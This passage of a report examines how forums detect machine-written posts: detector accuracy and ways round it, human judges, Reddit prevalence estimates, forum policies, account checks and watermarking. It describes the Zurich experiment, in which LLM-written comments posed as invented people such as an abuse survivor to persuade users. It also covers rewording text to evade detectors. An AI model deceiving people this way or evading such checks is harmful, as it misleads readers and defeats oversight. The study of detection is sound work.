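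Zhou and Zhan then tried a simpler classifier that used only seven surface features, such as hashtags, punctuation and length. It scored 0.78 at separating original human posts from factual machine-written ones, while the retrained detector scored 0.73 on the same task. After the researchers evened out the surface differences, the retrained detector's score fell to 0.59. Much of its earlier score had come from details like hashtag use, which anyone can change.

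A determined operator can make detection even harder by training a private LLM on social media posts. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, generated 505,159 posts on 11 controversial topics, some of them with LLMs trained in this way. Detection worked reasonably well when the detector's developers had access to the LLM that wrote the posts, but much less well when they didn't. Replies pasted from ordinary ChatGPT are easier to detect.

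The commercial detectors did far better than the free ones when Jabarian and Imas tested both, so these poor results don't directly apply to them. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts, including 50 Reddit posts, and 200 machine-written ones, and neither made an error. But a perfect score on 50 posts is still consistent with a false positive rate of 6%, and the texts came from a public benchmark that detector companies may have used in development. There doesn't seem to be a large outside test of the commercial detectors on ordinary forum comments yet, which would be more informative than any of these results.

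### Newer models and reworded text

Commercial detectors can still identify text from newer LLMs when the prompt is simple. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three detectors on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models wrote 297 passages of about 500 words from prompts such as a request for a story about a lost dog. Pangram caught all of them, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two.

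On 495 human passages, Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction.

The detectors did worse when each model had examples of a particular author's writing to imitate. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing accounted for most of Pangram's and GPTZero's misses. For imitations of bloggers, which are closer to forum posts, the miss rates were 4%, 6% and 19%.

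Some companies sell tools that reword machine-written text to get it past detectors. Jabarian and Imas ran all their machine-written passages through one such tool. Pangram still caught at least 95% of every kind of text from every LLM. GPTZero's detection rate fell to between 23% and 74%, and Originality.ai's to between 79% and 98%.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for Pangram. Pangram and GPTZero each detected fewer than 4% of AI-rewritten scientific abstracts once these had been reworded. The two studies used different texts and possibly different rewording tools. A company can train its detector on the output of a rewording tool it knows about, but the toolmaker can respond with an update, so success against one tool is weak evidence that the detector will work against the next. Jabarian and Imas expect detectors and rewording tools to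 keep adapting to each other, so they recommend regular public audits.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

The best-known complaint about detectors is that they mistake non-native English for machine writing. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts the source of this complaint, a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues. Seven detectors of the time wrongly flagged more than half of a set of TOEFL essays by non-native English speakers, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

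The likely reason was vocabulary. The essays that all seven detectors flagged had especially low perplexity. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the wording, and more of the American pupils' essays after ChatGPT simplified it.

That finding no longer seems to hold for the leading commercial detectors, at least on essays. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined applications to an American master's programme, each with at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. Among people who applied before they could have used ChatGPT, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants and Pangram from 0.3%, and the rates per essay were lower still. The study found no sign of a higher rate for international applicants or for those who had taken English tests. Applicants to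 a competitive graduate programme probably write better English than many forum members, so the result suggests, but doesn't establish, that these detectors would rarely flag the Lisbon member's unaided posts.

The free detectors are much less consistent. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, using texts from before ChatGPT to measure false positives. *Binoculars* flagged almost none of these older texts, *Fast-DetectGPT* flagged 25%, and a simple method based on word probabilities flagged all of them. The study had no comparison group of native speakers, so it shows that some detectors fail on academic prose, but not whether they fail more often on writing by non-native speakers.

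Park and colleagues had a second version of every manuscript, corrected by a professional editor. One of the three researchers works for the company that sold the editing. The corrections raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25% to 32% but lowered another detector's, MAGE's, from 17% to 8%. Because the edits were the same for both detectors, the two must have been reacting to different features of the prose.

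The effect of a writer's language background may also depend on the language they write in. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) repeated the comparison in Czech and found that non-native speakers' essays were on average less predictable than native speakers', the reverse of the English result. A detector that flags predictable text would be more likely to wrongly flag the native speakers' essays.

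Autistic writers have also reported being falsely accused of using AI. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) tested whether a detector would flag autistic people's writing more often, using OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general ones. When the researchers cut longer posts to exactly 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. They couldn't know who was autistic, and some of the later posts may have been machine-written. The main limitation is that the detector dates from 2019, so the result is weak evidence about Pangram or GPTZero.

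The low rates are also odd because what appears to be the same OpenAI detector flagged 95% of human passages in the NBER test and 93% of Park and colleagues' manuscripts. Perhaps it works better on Reddit posts, but the research teams may also have interpreted its two outputs, "real" and "fake", differently.

### Text that a person wrote and a chatbot edited

Edited text has no single correct label, so a detector's error rate on it depends on what the tester counts as an error. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* includes a test in which an LLM refined scientific abstracts that people were presumed to have written. The researchers counted every flag as a false positive because they considered a person to be the source. Pangram flagged 64% of the refined abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Neither detector flagged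 any of the 2013 to 2015 abstracts before the LLM refined them.

This rate is much higher than in the peer-review test, where Pangram labelled only 3% of polished reviews "AI". Part of the difference may be that the LLM changed the reviews less, since its prompts told it to keep the content. The abstract study also counted any score of 0.5 or more as a flag. On the scale of Pangram's 3.3 series, that would include texts labelled "moderately AI-assisted", which many people would accept as a description of a refined abstract. A forum that allows polishing could wrongly penalise fewer posts by acting only on the highest label.

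Identifying which parts of a text an LLM wrote is even harder. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2024 study of texts that people had written together with an LLM. Detectors did poorly when segments were short, when the human and the LLM took turns frequently, and when the human had edited the LLM's sentences. A forum reply has all three problems if a member edits two chatbot sentences and inserts them between three of her own.

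People don't necessarily do better with mixtures. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, raters judged texts that ranged from purely human to purely machine-written, and the option to answer "mixture" apparently tempted them. Of 30 purely human texts, they called 12 a mixture and 13 AI-generated, and got 5 right. Of 30 purely machine-written texts, they called 17 a mixture and got 3 right.

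### Human readers

Even without mixtures, most people do little better than chance. In *TURING*, a study by Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 214 people judged 500 texts of ten kinds, half of them machine-written, and were right about 59% of the time. For *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, who couldn't reliably tell human from machine writing. In an earlier experiment with online profiles from sites such as OkCupid and Airbnb, accuracy was 50% to 52%, according to Stanford HAI, a university AI institute.

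LinkedIn posts are closer to forum posts than news articles are. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers recognised 67% of the human posts but only 43% of those that an LLM had altered. They mostly assumed that a person had written the posts. Even so, they wrongly called human posts AI 48 times and correctly called them human 144 times. Telling the LLM not to sound like AI didn't make its posts harder to recognise.

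People seem to be better at recognizing chatbots when they suspect they might be talking to one. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of 30 studies of text, images and voices, includes an experiment with conversations. Participants who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't.

Experience with chatbots helps much more, judging by a small but careful study. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had nine people read 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. The four readers who never used LLMs for writing caught 57% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, while feeling quite confident. The five who often used LLMs to write or edit caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%.

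These five then read another 240 articles, including some by other LLMs and some that an LLM had reworded or written to avoid detection. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once. Pangram was the only detector in the same test that was nearly as accurate. GPTZero caught 85% of the machine-written articles overall and fewer than half of those written to evade detection.

The experts had to explain every decision, and the explanations show what they looked for.

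| Cue | Share of explanations mentioning it | What the experts noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Words that LLMs overuse, such as "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | Stock patterns such as "not only … but also", and lists of exactly three things |
| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | Flawless grammar, where people make small errors |
| Originality | 24% | Safe writing without surprises or humour |
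| Quotations | 22% | Quoted people who all sound alike |
| Clarity | 20% | Too much explanation and irrelevant detail |

*From Russell and colleagues. One explanation could mention several cues.*

The inexperienced readers looked at some of the same kinds of clues as the experts but misinterpreted them. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and thought that people were more likely than LLMs to write grammatical sentences. Vocabulary sometimes misled the experts too. Nearly a third of their explanations for wrongly flagging a human-written article mentioned it, typically because the author had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

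A single expert is much less reliable than the vote of all five. One expert caught only 17% of the ordinary articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI model, and none of those it wrote when told to avoid typical signs of AI. This was mainly because the expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. Nearly everyone writes informally on forums, so a reader who did the same there would miss almost any chatbot-written post. Another expert wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch.

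It is also unclear how well the experts would do on forum posts. The human articles came from publications such as *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*, whereas a three-line reply has little structure and no quotations to examine. Russell and colleagues make no claims about social media posts, and they think manual review can't keep up with the volume of forum moderation. They paid each reader $2 per text, so one verdict from five readers cost $10.

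Two further results suggest that accurate readers exist beyond one small sample. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), 19 annotators averaged 88% accuracy across 16 datasets in nine languages. Five admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' study did worse, with an AUROC of 0.70 on 100 essays. The study scored their ratings against GPTZero's labels because nobody knew for certain how the applicants had written the essays. One officer also gave almost every essay the same rating.

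Practice may close some of the gap. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers read pairs of texts and picked the one a person had written. Those who learned immediately whether they were right became more accurate and better at recognizing when they were unsure. Moderators seldom get such feedback, because an accused member may deny using a chatbot or leave. A forum could provide it to moderators by pairing old replies with a chatbot's answers to the same questions.

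## How common are machine-written posts, and what do forums do about them?

Researchers estimate how many forum posts were written by chatbots by running a detector on a sample and using its scores, because nobody can check the origin of millions of old comments. Two large studies of Reddit found fairly little machine-written text, but both relied mainly on Fast-DetectGPT, a free detector that misses many chatbot replies.

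### Two attempts to measure it on Reddit

La Cava and colleagues chose 51 of Reddit's 1,000 largest communities, or subreddits, and collected their comments from 2022 to 2024. To be confident that the comments they counted were machine-written, they kept only those of at least 250 tokens and flagged a comment only if the detector gave a probability of machine origin of 99% or more. Few of the 9 million comments that long were flagged. The flagged share rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and levelled off from about September 2023, though it varied a lot between communities.

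| Type of community | Subreddit with the highest monthly share | Share of comments flagged | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | r/teenagers | 8.5% | February 2023 |
| Social support | r/malefashionadvice | 7.7% | July 2023 |
| Information | r/askscience | 6.3% | July 2023 |
| Casual chat | r/funny | 3.1% | May 2023 |
| Discussion | r/politics | 1.3% | September 2023 |

*From La Cava and colleagues. Shares are of comments with at least 250 tokens.*

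Some of these peaks may not reflect a rise in machine-written comments. Two date from July 2023, in a summer when many subreddits restricted posting to protest against Reddit's new prices for access to its data. If r/askscience and r/malefashionadvice had fewer comments than usual that month, a few flagged ones would have made up a larger share. In r/teenagers, the detector was already flagging comments before ChatGPT existed. La Cava and colleagues looked at some of these and found repetitive text with little punctuation, which they attribute to older text generators. Teenagers seem at least as likely to have written them, and the detector may have flagged them because repetitive text is easy for an LLM to predict.

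At the peak, an average of about 2% of active users had posted flagged comments. The detector flagged between 10% and 40% of what these users wrote. They could be people who sometimes paste in a chatbot's answer, or bot accounts that post only machine-written text, much of which a detector set this strictly misses.

Flagged comments did at least as well as others in Reddit's voting. La Cava and colleagues compared the two groups in 102 combinations of subreddit and month and found no consistent difference in 76 of them. The flagged comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26. They were also longer, and the comparison didn't account for topic or the author's popularity, so readers may not prefer chatbot prose. Still, these results give forums no reason to expect that downvotes will bury machine-written comments.

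The other study, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, began with the question of whether people had stopped asking strangers for advice. It compared 26 advice communities, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with 90 hobby communities. The number of posts in the advice communities did not fall in the six months after ChatGPT's release, but that would also be true if machine-written posts had replaced those of people who left.

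To test for that, the researchers scored 274,411 posts and 223,775 comments from 2021–22 and 2024–25. They never labelled any single post as machine-written. They compared changes in the average score, so that if the detector had always scored a community's members too high, the error would cancel out. The calculation for posts was

$$\text{extra machine-written share} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{advice}} - \Delta_{\text{hobby}}}{S}$$

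where each $\Delta$ is the change in a group's average score between the two periods, and $S$ is how far known machine-written posts scored above human ones. The average fell by 0.102 in the advice communities and by 0.155 in the hobby communities, a difference of 0.053. Posts that GPT-4o had written for the test scored 2.48 above human posts, which gives an extra share of 2.1 percentage points. Using GLM-5.2, the hardest of the four test models to detect, $S$ is 1.56 and the extra share is 3.4 points. The uncertainty is considerable, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 6.5 points for the GLM-5.2 figure.

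The average fell in both groups, which is odd because more machine-written text should have raised it. Something else about Reddit posts must have changed, and the estimate is right only if that change affected both groups equally. One known change is that posts got longer. The share with the 200 characters needed for scoring doubled from 21% to 42% among hobby posts and rose from 54% to 75% in the advice communities. Adjusting for the length of the scored posts barely changed the result.

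For comments, *Fast-DetectGPT* could reliably detect only GPT-4o's replies. Scaled to GPT-4o, its scores implied that the machine-written share had fallen by 5.7 points in advice communities relative to hobby ones. That is hard to believe, because there was hardly any machine-written text before ChatGPT, so the share would have to have grown much more in hobby communities, such as knitting and houseplant forums, than in advice communities, such as legal forums. *Binoculars*, which could also detect replies by Claude Sonnet 4, put the change at less than one point, with a margin of error of a few points either way.

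### What a low estimate leaves open

Neither study estimates the share of all Reddit posts that are machine-written. The comparison of advice and hobby communities measures only the difference between them, so a 10-point rise in the machine-written share of both would have given a result of zero. La Cava and colleagues report what their detector flagged at a very strict 99% threshold, and their estimate doubled when they lowered the threshold to 95%.

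Turning a flagged share into an actual share requires the detector's error rates. If $q$ is the share of posts flagged, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the base rate is

$$b = \frac{q - f}{d - f}$$

Suppose a detector flags 2% of a forum's current comments and 0.5% of its comments from before ChatGPT. If the detector catches 60% of machine-written comments, about 2.5% of current comments are machine-written. If it catches only 20%, the share is 7.7%. The forum can measure the false-positive rate $f$ from the old comments, but it can only guess the detection rate $d$, which depends on which chatbots members use and how they prompt them.

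Estimates of the share of machine-written comments can be far too low when members use a chatbot that the detector barely recognises. In the Reddit test, replies by the least detectable LLM scored only 0.20 above human comments, compared with 1.15 for GPT-4o's. If that LLM had written 10% of all comments, the average score would have risen by 0.02, and a researcher who assumed the text came from GPT-4o would have estimated the share at 1.7%.

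Both studies also left out much of what appears on Reddit, including short comments, where detectors do worst. The help-seeking study also excluded deleted and removed items, so a low figure there could partly reflect volunteer moderators' removal of chatbot posts. Neither study identifies bot accounts that copy old human comments, because text detectors look for machine-written text. The data end in December 2024 and November 2025, so they can't show whether things have changed since.

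The results still count against the common claim that bots write most of Reddit. An earlier study, cited by La Cava and colleagues, estimated that about 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts were AI-generated, and Gilbert's figure of 5% is of the same order. Most of Reddit could be machine-written only if nearly all the machine-written text were short, heavily disguised or from LLMs that these detectors can't recognise. Even if the figure for the whole site is a few percent, the share could be much higher in one subreddit, or a few accounts could have a lot of influence in one debate.

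### The r/changemyview experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts of that kind on r/changemyview, a subreddit of almost 4 million members, from November 2024 to March 2025. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies they find convincing. The subreddit's rules forbid AI-generated comments, and the researchers did not tell its members or moderators what they were doing.

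Their own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure:

1. An LLM selected new posts that it could answer without knowing about events after 2023.
2. The software randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For "generic" replies, the LLM saw only the post. For "personalised" ones, it also received guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another LLM had made from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. "Community aligned" replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.
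3. The software generated 16 candidate replies, and an LLM chose the best in a knockout tournament.
4. An account posted the winner after a random delay of between ten minutes and three hours.

The personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the community-aligned ones 9%, compared with 3% for ordinary members' direct replies to posts. These rates come from 478 of the 1,061 posts that the accounts replied to, because the researchers discarded every post that was later deleted. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, also object that the study didn't control for bots and trolls, so some of the posters the LLMs persuaded may have been LLMs themselves.

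Many of the comments relied on invented personal histories. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the accounts posed as a survivor of statutory rape, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The outlet reported more than 1,700 comments in total, a figure that presumably includes follow-up replies. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the accounts' tactics, used a released set of 1,532 comments.

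The researchers reported that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. But Logan MacGregor, who later became a moderator of the subreddit, recalls in Community Signal's podcast *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment* that he had identified one of the accounts as a bot. He suspected a foreign disinformation campaign, but couldn't make sense of the comments as propaganda and never reported the account. Other members may also have kept suspicions to themselves, so the lack of complaints doesn't prove that the accounts fooled everyone. Nobody exposed the accounts, and the moderators found out about them in March 2025, when the researchers emailed them.

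Reading more carefully would probably not have helped the moderators much. The accounts posted about 14 comments a day on a subreddit that, according to MacGregor, receives tens of thousands. Even if the subreddit received only 10,000 a day, the accounts' comments would have been 0.14% of the total. At that volume, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would have flagged about 100 human comments a day to find at most 14 from the experiment. With a rate of 0.1%, it would have flagged about 10 human comments a day, few enough for moderators to check each one. The subreddit would still have needed a detector that accurate on short comments, and money to pay for the scanning.

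Reddit's own systems did better than its readers. The researchers disclosed 34 accounts, and Alpert and Adams report that Reddit had removed 21 of them. MacGregor remembers a total of about 31 but agrees that 13 got through. Reddit said it learned of the experiment only after it was over, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. That is consistent with the removals, because a spam filter can remove an account without anyone at the company finding out who ran it.

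The moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The university at first refused to block publication, saying that the findings were important and the risks minimal, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). After the public reaction, it said the results would not be published.

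The researchers called these accounts "semi-automated" and said that a member of the team had reviewed every comment for harmful content. By this description, they were not quite bot accounts, because a person was involved in each post, but LLMs had written all the comments and the people described in them did not exist.

### LessWrong's blocks for chatbot text

Some forums have made rules about wording. LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, used to tell authors who wrote with an LLM to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators admit that the style rule amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently against new members but very inconsistently against established ones.

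In March 2026, they replaced that guideline with a rule requiring labelled blocks. Authors can include as much LLM text as they like if they put it in a block whose header names the model. The rule covers text an LLM wrote, even if a person then edited it, and a person's text that an LLM substantially rewrote. It doesn't cover code, light editing, or facts and arguments that the author found with an LLM's help but put into their own words.

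The site runs a detector on posts, excluding text inside LLM blocks, and automatically rejects any that score above a threshold. Posts by established members used to be exempt. When the moderators extended the check to everyone, they also lowered the threshold, which means more rejections. They also rarely approve a new member's first post if it consists mostly of LLM blocks.

The moderators' main argument is that a post is a kind of testimony. If an author writes that a result surprised them, readers take this as a report of what the author felt. An LLM that edits the post may add a surprise that never occurred, or make a claim sound more certain than the author is. On this view, even an accurate and well-written LLM paragraph misleads readers if it appears under a person's name without a label.

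Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who writes for the site, objected that the rule would treat careful work as junk. Nanda often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose using samples of Nanda's earlier writing, and edits the result. Several of Nanda's most popular posts had substantial LLM help. Nanda said that if a rule had required labels on all of them, the choice would have been to break it or publish elsewhere. Nanda proposed a tag showing how much an LLM had contributed.

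A moderator replied that a label such as "50% AI-written" would not help, because readers still couldn't tell which of the reported experiences were real. Nanda then suggested letting authors state that they stood by every word. The moderators didn't trust authors to judge this correctly, and said even highly rated members had often got it wrong. They offered to check individual posts before publication and exempt those that really expressed the author's views. They also said that cleaning up a dictated draft was different from having an LLM write one, and that Nanda's posts were fine.

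Nanda's posts had all scored zero on the site's detector, which settled the matter for Nanda but also shows a weakness in the policy. The rule depends on how an author produced the text, while the detector analyzes only the wording. An author who used an LLM just as heavily, but took much less care over whether the result was true, could get the same score. The policy also doesn't clearly distinguish light editing from substantial editing. In it, the moderators wrote only that they would know substantial editing when they saw it. In the discussion below the policy, one of them put the line somewhere between changing a few individual sentences and rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs.

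Another member was two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts, which they dictated and Claude cleaned up, and said it would be very sad to have to put it all in LLM blocks. The member later reread the drafts, found them basically useless to other readers, and rewrote nearly every sentence by hand. The member mostly blamed the dictation, which had left out too much explanation, rather than Claude. Even so, this is the sort of misjudgement the moderators had in mind.

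The blocks also confused some readers, who thought that only the first paragraph under the header came from an LLM, even though the site sets blocks in a different typeface. Others pointed out that when a person and an LLM work on the same sentences, there is no clear place to start or end a block.

The policy now includes advice for people in the Lisbon member's position, which is to write in their own language and ask an LLM for a direct translation without rewriting. According to the moderators, the results usually read well and don't trigger the detector. This leaves the author's content intact if the LLM follows the instruction, but the member has to be able to tell whether it did.

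### Automatic labels on the EA Forum

The EA Forum, where members of the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good, first asked authors to disclose their use of LLMs. It stopped on July 3, 2026, because readers learned very little from the disclosures. Some authors added a notice even though they had used an LLM only for research or not at all. The people whose disclosures mattered most were the least likely to make them honestly, and some posted low-effort generated text under a statement that they had substantially edited it and endorsed it.

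The moderators had been using Pangram behind the scenes to decide whether a post needed a disclosure, and they found it "remarkably accurate". This was only their impression, since they usually had no independent way of knowing how an author had written a post. The Pangram score now determines whether a new post gets no label or is labelled "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators chose broad bands so that small errors in the score would matter less, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing would get no label.

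An author who disagrees with a label can email the moderators or report their own post with an explanation. Saving a draft runs the detector within a few seconds, so an honest author can sort out a mistaken label before anyone else sees it. Someone who wants to pass off generated text as their own can also use this check to keep rewording the text until the label disappears.

If the detector wrongly flags a human-written post, LessWrong may keep it off the site, while the EA Forum gives it an embarrassing label but leaves it readable. The EA Forum can therefore tolerate a higher false positive rate, although many readers may skip labeled posts. Both forums apply these rules to posts, which tend to be long. A forum made up mostly of three-line replies could use the same labels, but the detector's scores would be much less reliable.

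The moderators also considered relying on votes alone. They rejected this because LLMs can produce posts that look worth reading but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, and readers waste time on these posts before voting them down. The moderators rejected a complete ban because some authors find LLMs useful for expressing their ideas and some readers don't mind the result.

When the forum still required disclosures, one member complained that putting them at the top spoiled an essay's opening line, which should draw the reader in. A moderator replied that disclosures were there to help readers, who would see a notice at the bottom too late. The new label largely resolves that dispute because it sits outside the text.

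A more basic objection was that the rule targets a post's wording, when the research behind it matters more. Someone can rewrite an LLM's faulty research in their own words and get no label, while someone who checks every claim and goes through many drafts with an LLM gets one. Another member answered that readers can judge for themselves whether an argument is sound, but can't see whose words they are reading. This member came to the forum to talk to people and wanted to know when the words were an AI's. No detector setting could satisfy both members, because they wanted different things. A member who cares mainly about accuracy would learn more from a list of the claims an author had checked than from a Pangram score.

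### Reddit's checks on accounts

Reddit concentrates on accounts rather than wording. A sitewide rule about wording would not suit it, because its subreddits disagree about AI-written text and many comments are too short for a detector to judge. On March 25, 2026, the company announced that accounts showing signs of automation would have to confirm that a person was behind them. Most users would never see this check. Openly automated accounts, such as one that posts reminders on request, can carry an [App] label. In July 2026, Reddit also introduced LLM-based spam-detection systems.

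Reddit says that it removes about 100,000 accounts a day. The figure is a measure of how much automated sign-up Reddit faces, but not of how many bots remain, since the operator of a removed account can open another within minutes. If Reddit removed twice as many accounts next year, its filters might have improved or spammers might have created more accounts.

Digg, an older rival of Reddit that relaunched as a community site in early 2026, shut down within months and largely blamed automated accounts. Votes decide what people see on such a site, so bots can ruin it just by voting, and a text detector would not catch them.

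Posting speed, one of the signals Reddit uses, is easy to misread. Suppose a 200-word reply appears 20 seconds after a question. A person typing 40 words a minute would have needed five minutes, so either the account is automated or someone pasted the text. A single fast reply proves little, but an account that does this hundreds of times, at all hours of the day and night, is probably run by a script. Platforms can also check whether many accounts share an internet address or device, vote for the same posts within seconds of each other, or were all created on the same afternoon. Volunteer moderators can't see most of this because they have access to an account's public posts but not to the company's login records.

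An operator who knows about these signals can imitate a person's habits. The Zurich accounts waited at least ten minutes before replying, which would have defeated a simple test of speed. But slowing down limits how much each account can post, so an operator who wants the same volume needs more accounts, and those are more likely to share a device or an address. This makes behavioural checks better at catching mass spam than at catching a few accounts that post slowly in one debate. The checks can also mistake real people for bots, such as a member who reads the forum through a script or answers the same beginner's question every week with the same saved paragraph.

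### What a human check proves

The ways to pass Reddit's check include passkeys and World ID, which prove different things. A passkey is a secret cryptographic key stored on a phone, computer or security key. When a site requests confirmation, the device usually requires a fingerprint, face scan or PIN before using the key to sign a response. The site receives the signature but never the fingerprint. If everything works as intended, the check shows that someone unlocked a device at that moment. It doesn't identify the person, who can create a separate passkey for each of many accounts.

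World ID is designed to show that its holder is a unique human being. To get the full version, a person has their eyes scanned by a device that converts the pattern of the iris into a code and checks that nobody has already registered that code. The person can prove to a website that they hold a valid ID without revealing which one. The proof can include an identifier that is always the same for that person on that site, so the site could notice when somebody uses one ID to verify a second account. The drawbacks are that people must be willing to be scanned and must live near a scanner, and that they can sell or lend their ID afterwards.

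Neither method shows who writes the posts. A member who copies chatbot answers into the baking forum would pass both checks without cheating. The owner of the sourdough script could also pass, by unlocking a phone once and then letting the script keep posting. Reddit could repeat the check whenever the account looked suspicious again, which would make it tedious to run hundreds of scripts but would barely inconvenience someone running only one.

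The Zurich researchers could probably have got past Reddit's checks as well. Reddit would not have asked the 13 accounts its systems missed to verify anything. For the other 21, a researcher could have supplied a passkey each time. A rule of one account per World ID would have been much harder to get around, since the team would have needed 34 people with scanned irises to run all its accounts. But Reddit has always let people keep several accounts, and many members use a separate one to discuss an illness or a divorce.

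## Can a provider mark its text so that it can be recognised later?

An LLM provider can watermark its text by replacing the random choice of each token with one that depends on a secret key. The watermark is evidence of where a post's wording came from, which checks on accounts don't provide. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all watermark at least some of their chatbots' text in this way, but none of them has opened its text checker to forums in general.

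### Replacing the dice with a secret function

Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, described one of the first such schemes in 2022, after five months of work at OpenAI. It uses a pseudorandom function, which always gives the same result for the same input, but whose results look random to anyone without the key. Before each token, the software runs this function on the key, the last few tokens and each candidate for the next one, which gives a number $r$ between 0 and 1 for each candidate. It then picks the candidate with the highest $r^{1/p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the LLM gave that candidate.

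In the invented baking example, four words could follow "Let the dough". Suppose the function gives them these numbers:

| | rest | rise | sit | sulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability $p$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.199 | 0.001 |
| Secret number $r$ | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| $r^{1/p}$ | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.01 | almost 0 |

The software picks "rise". "Sulk" has a higher $r$, but it is so improbable that the exponent of 1,000 wipes out its advantage.

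A different key or different preceding words would give different numbers, but "rest" would still be chosen half the time on average. This is because, if $r$ is random, $-\ln(r)/p$ behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate $p$. The token with the highest $r^{1/p}$ has the shortest wait. Since the rates of all the tokens add up to 1, each token comes first with probability $p$, the same as in ordinary random sampling.

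To check a text, the provider recomputes $r$ for every token and adds up $\ln(1/(1-r))$. In text written without the key, this averages 1 per token. In marked text it averages more, because the chosen tokens tend to have a high $r$. The word "rise", for example, contributes 2.3. The checker needs only the key and the text, not the prompt, so a strange request like the one about the capybara can't mislead the checker.

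With one fixed key, the scheme makes an LLM's repeated answers to the same prompt more alike, although each answer is normal on its own (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, *Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026). Providers can reduce this side effect by varying the starting point of the function.

OpenAI built a watermarking prototype but chose not to release it. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal, but most forum replies are shorter than that.

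### Counting green tokens

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed a scheme whose test is easier to follow. Before each token, the software uses the key and the preceding text to sort the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens. It then multiplies the probability of every green token by a fixed factor and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If "rise" is the only green word of the four and the factor is 2.7, its probability goes up from 30% to 54%, while that of "rest" falls from 50% to 33%. Unlike Aaronson's scheme, this one slightly changes the LLM's average output.

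A person who doesn't have the key will use green tokens only as often as chance predicts. If a text has $T$ tokens, $G$ of them are green, and $g$ is the share expected by chance, the test is

$$z = \frac{G - gT}{\sqrt{T\,g\,(1-g)}}$$

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what is expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the number of green tokens in unmarked text. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green ($g = 0.25$) and the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 45%. A post of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, then has 45 green tokens instead of the 25 expected by chance, so $z = 20/4.33$, or about 4.6. A 25-token post has about 11 instead of the expected 6, so $z$ is only about 2.3.

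| Length of post | Typical $z$ if marked | Human posts per million that reach this $z$ | Marked posts with $z$ above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 2.3 | about 10,000 | 10% |
| 100 tokens | 4.6 | about 2 | 69% |
| 200 tokens | 6.5 | far fewer than 1 | 99% |

*Calculated for g = 0.25 and 45% green tokens. The third column uses the normal approximation.*

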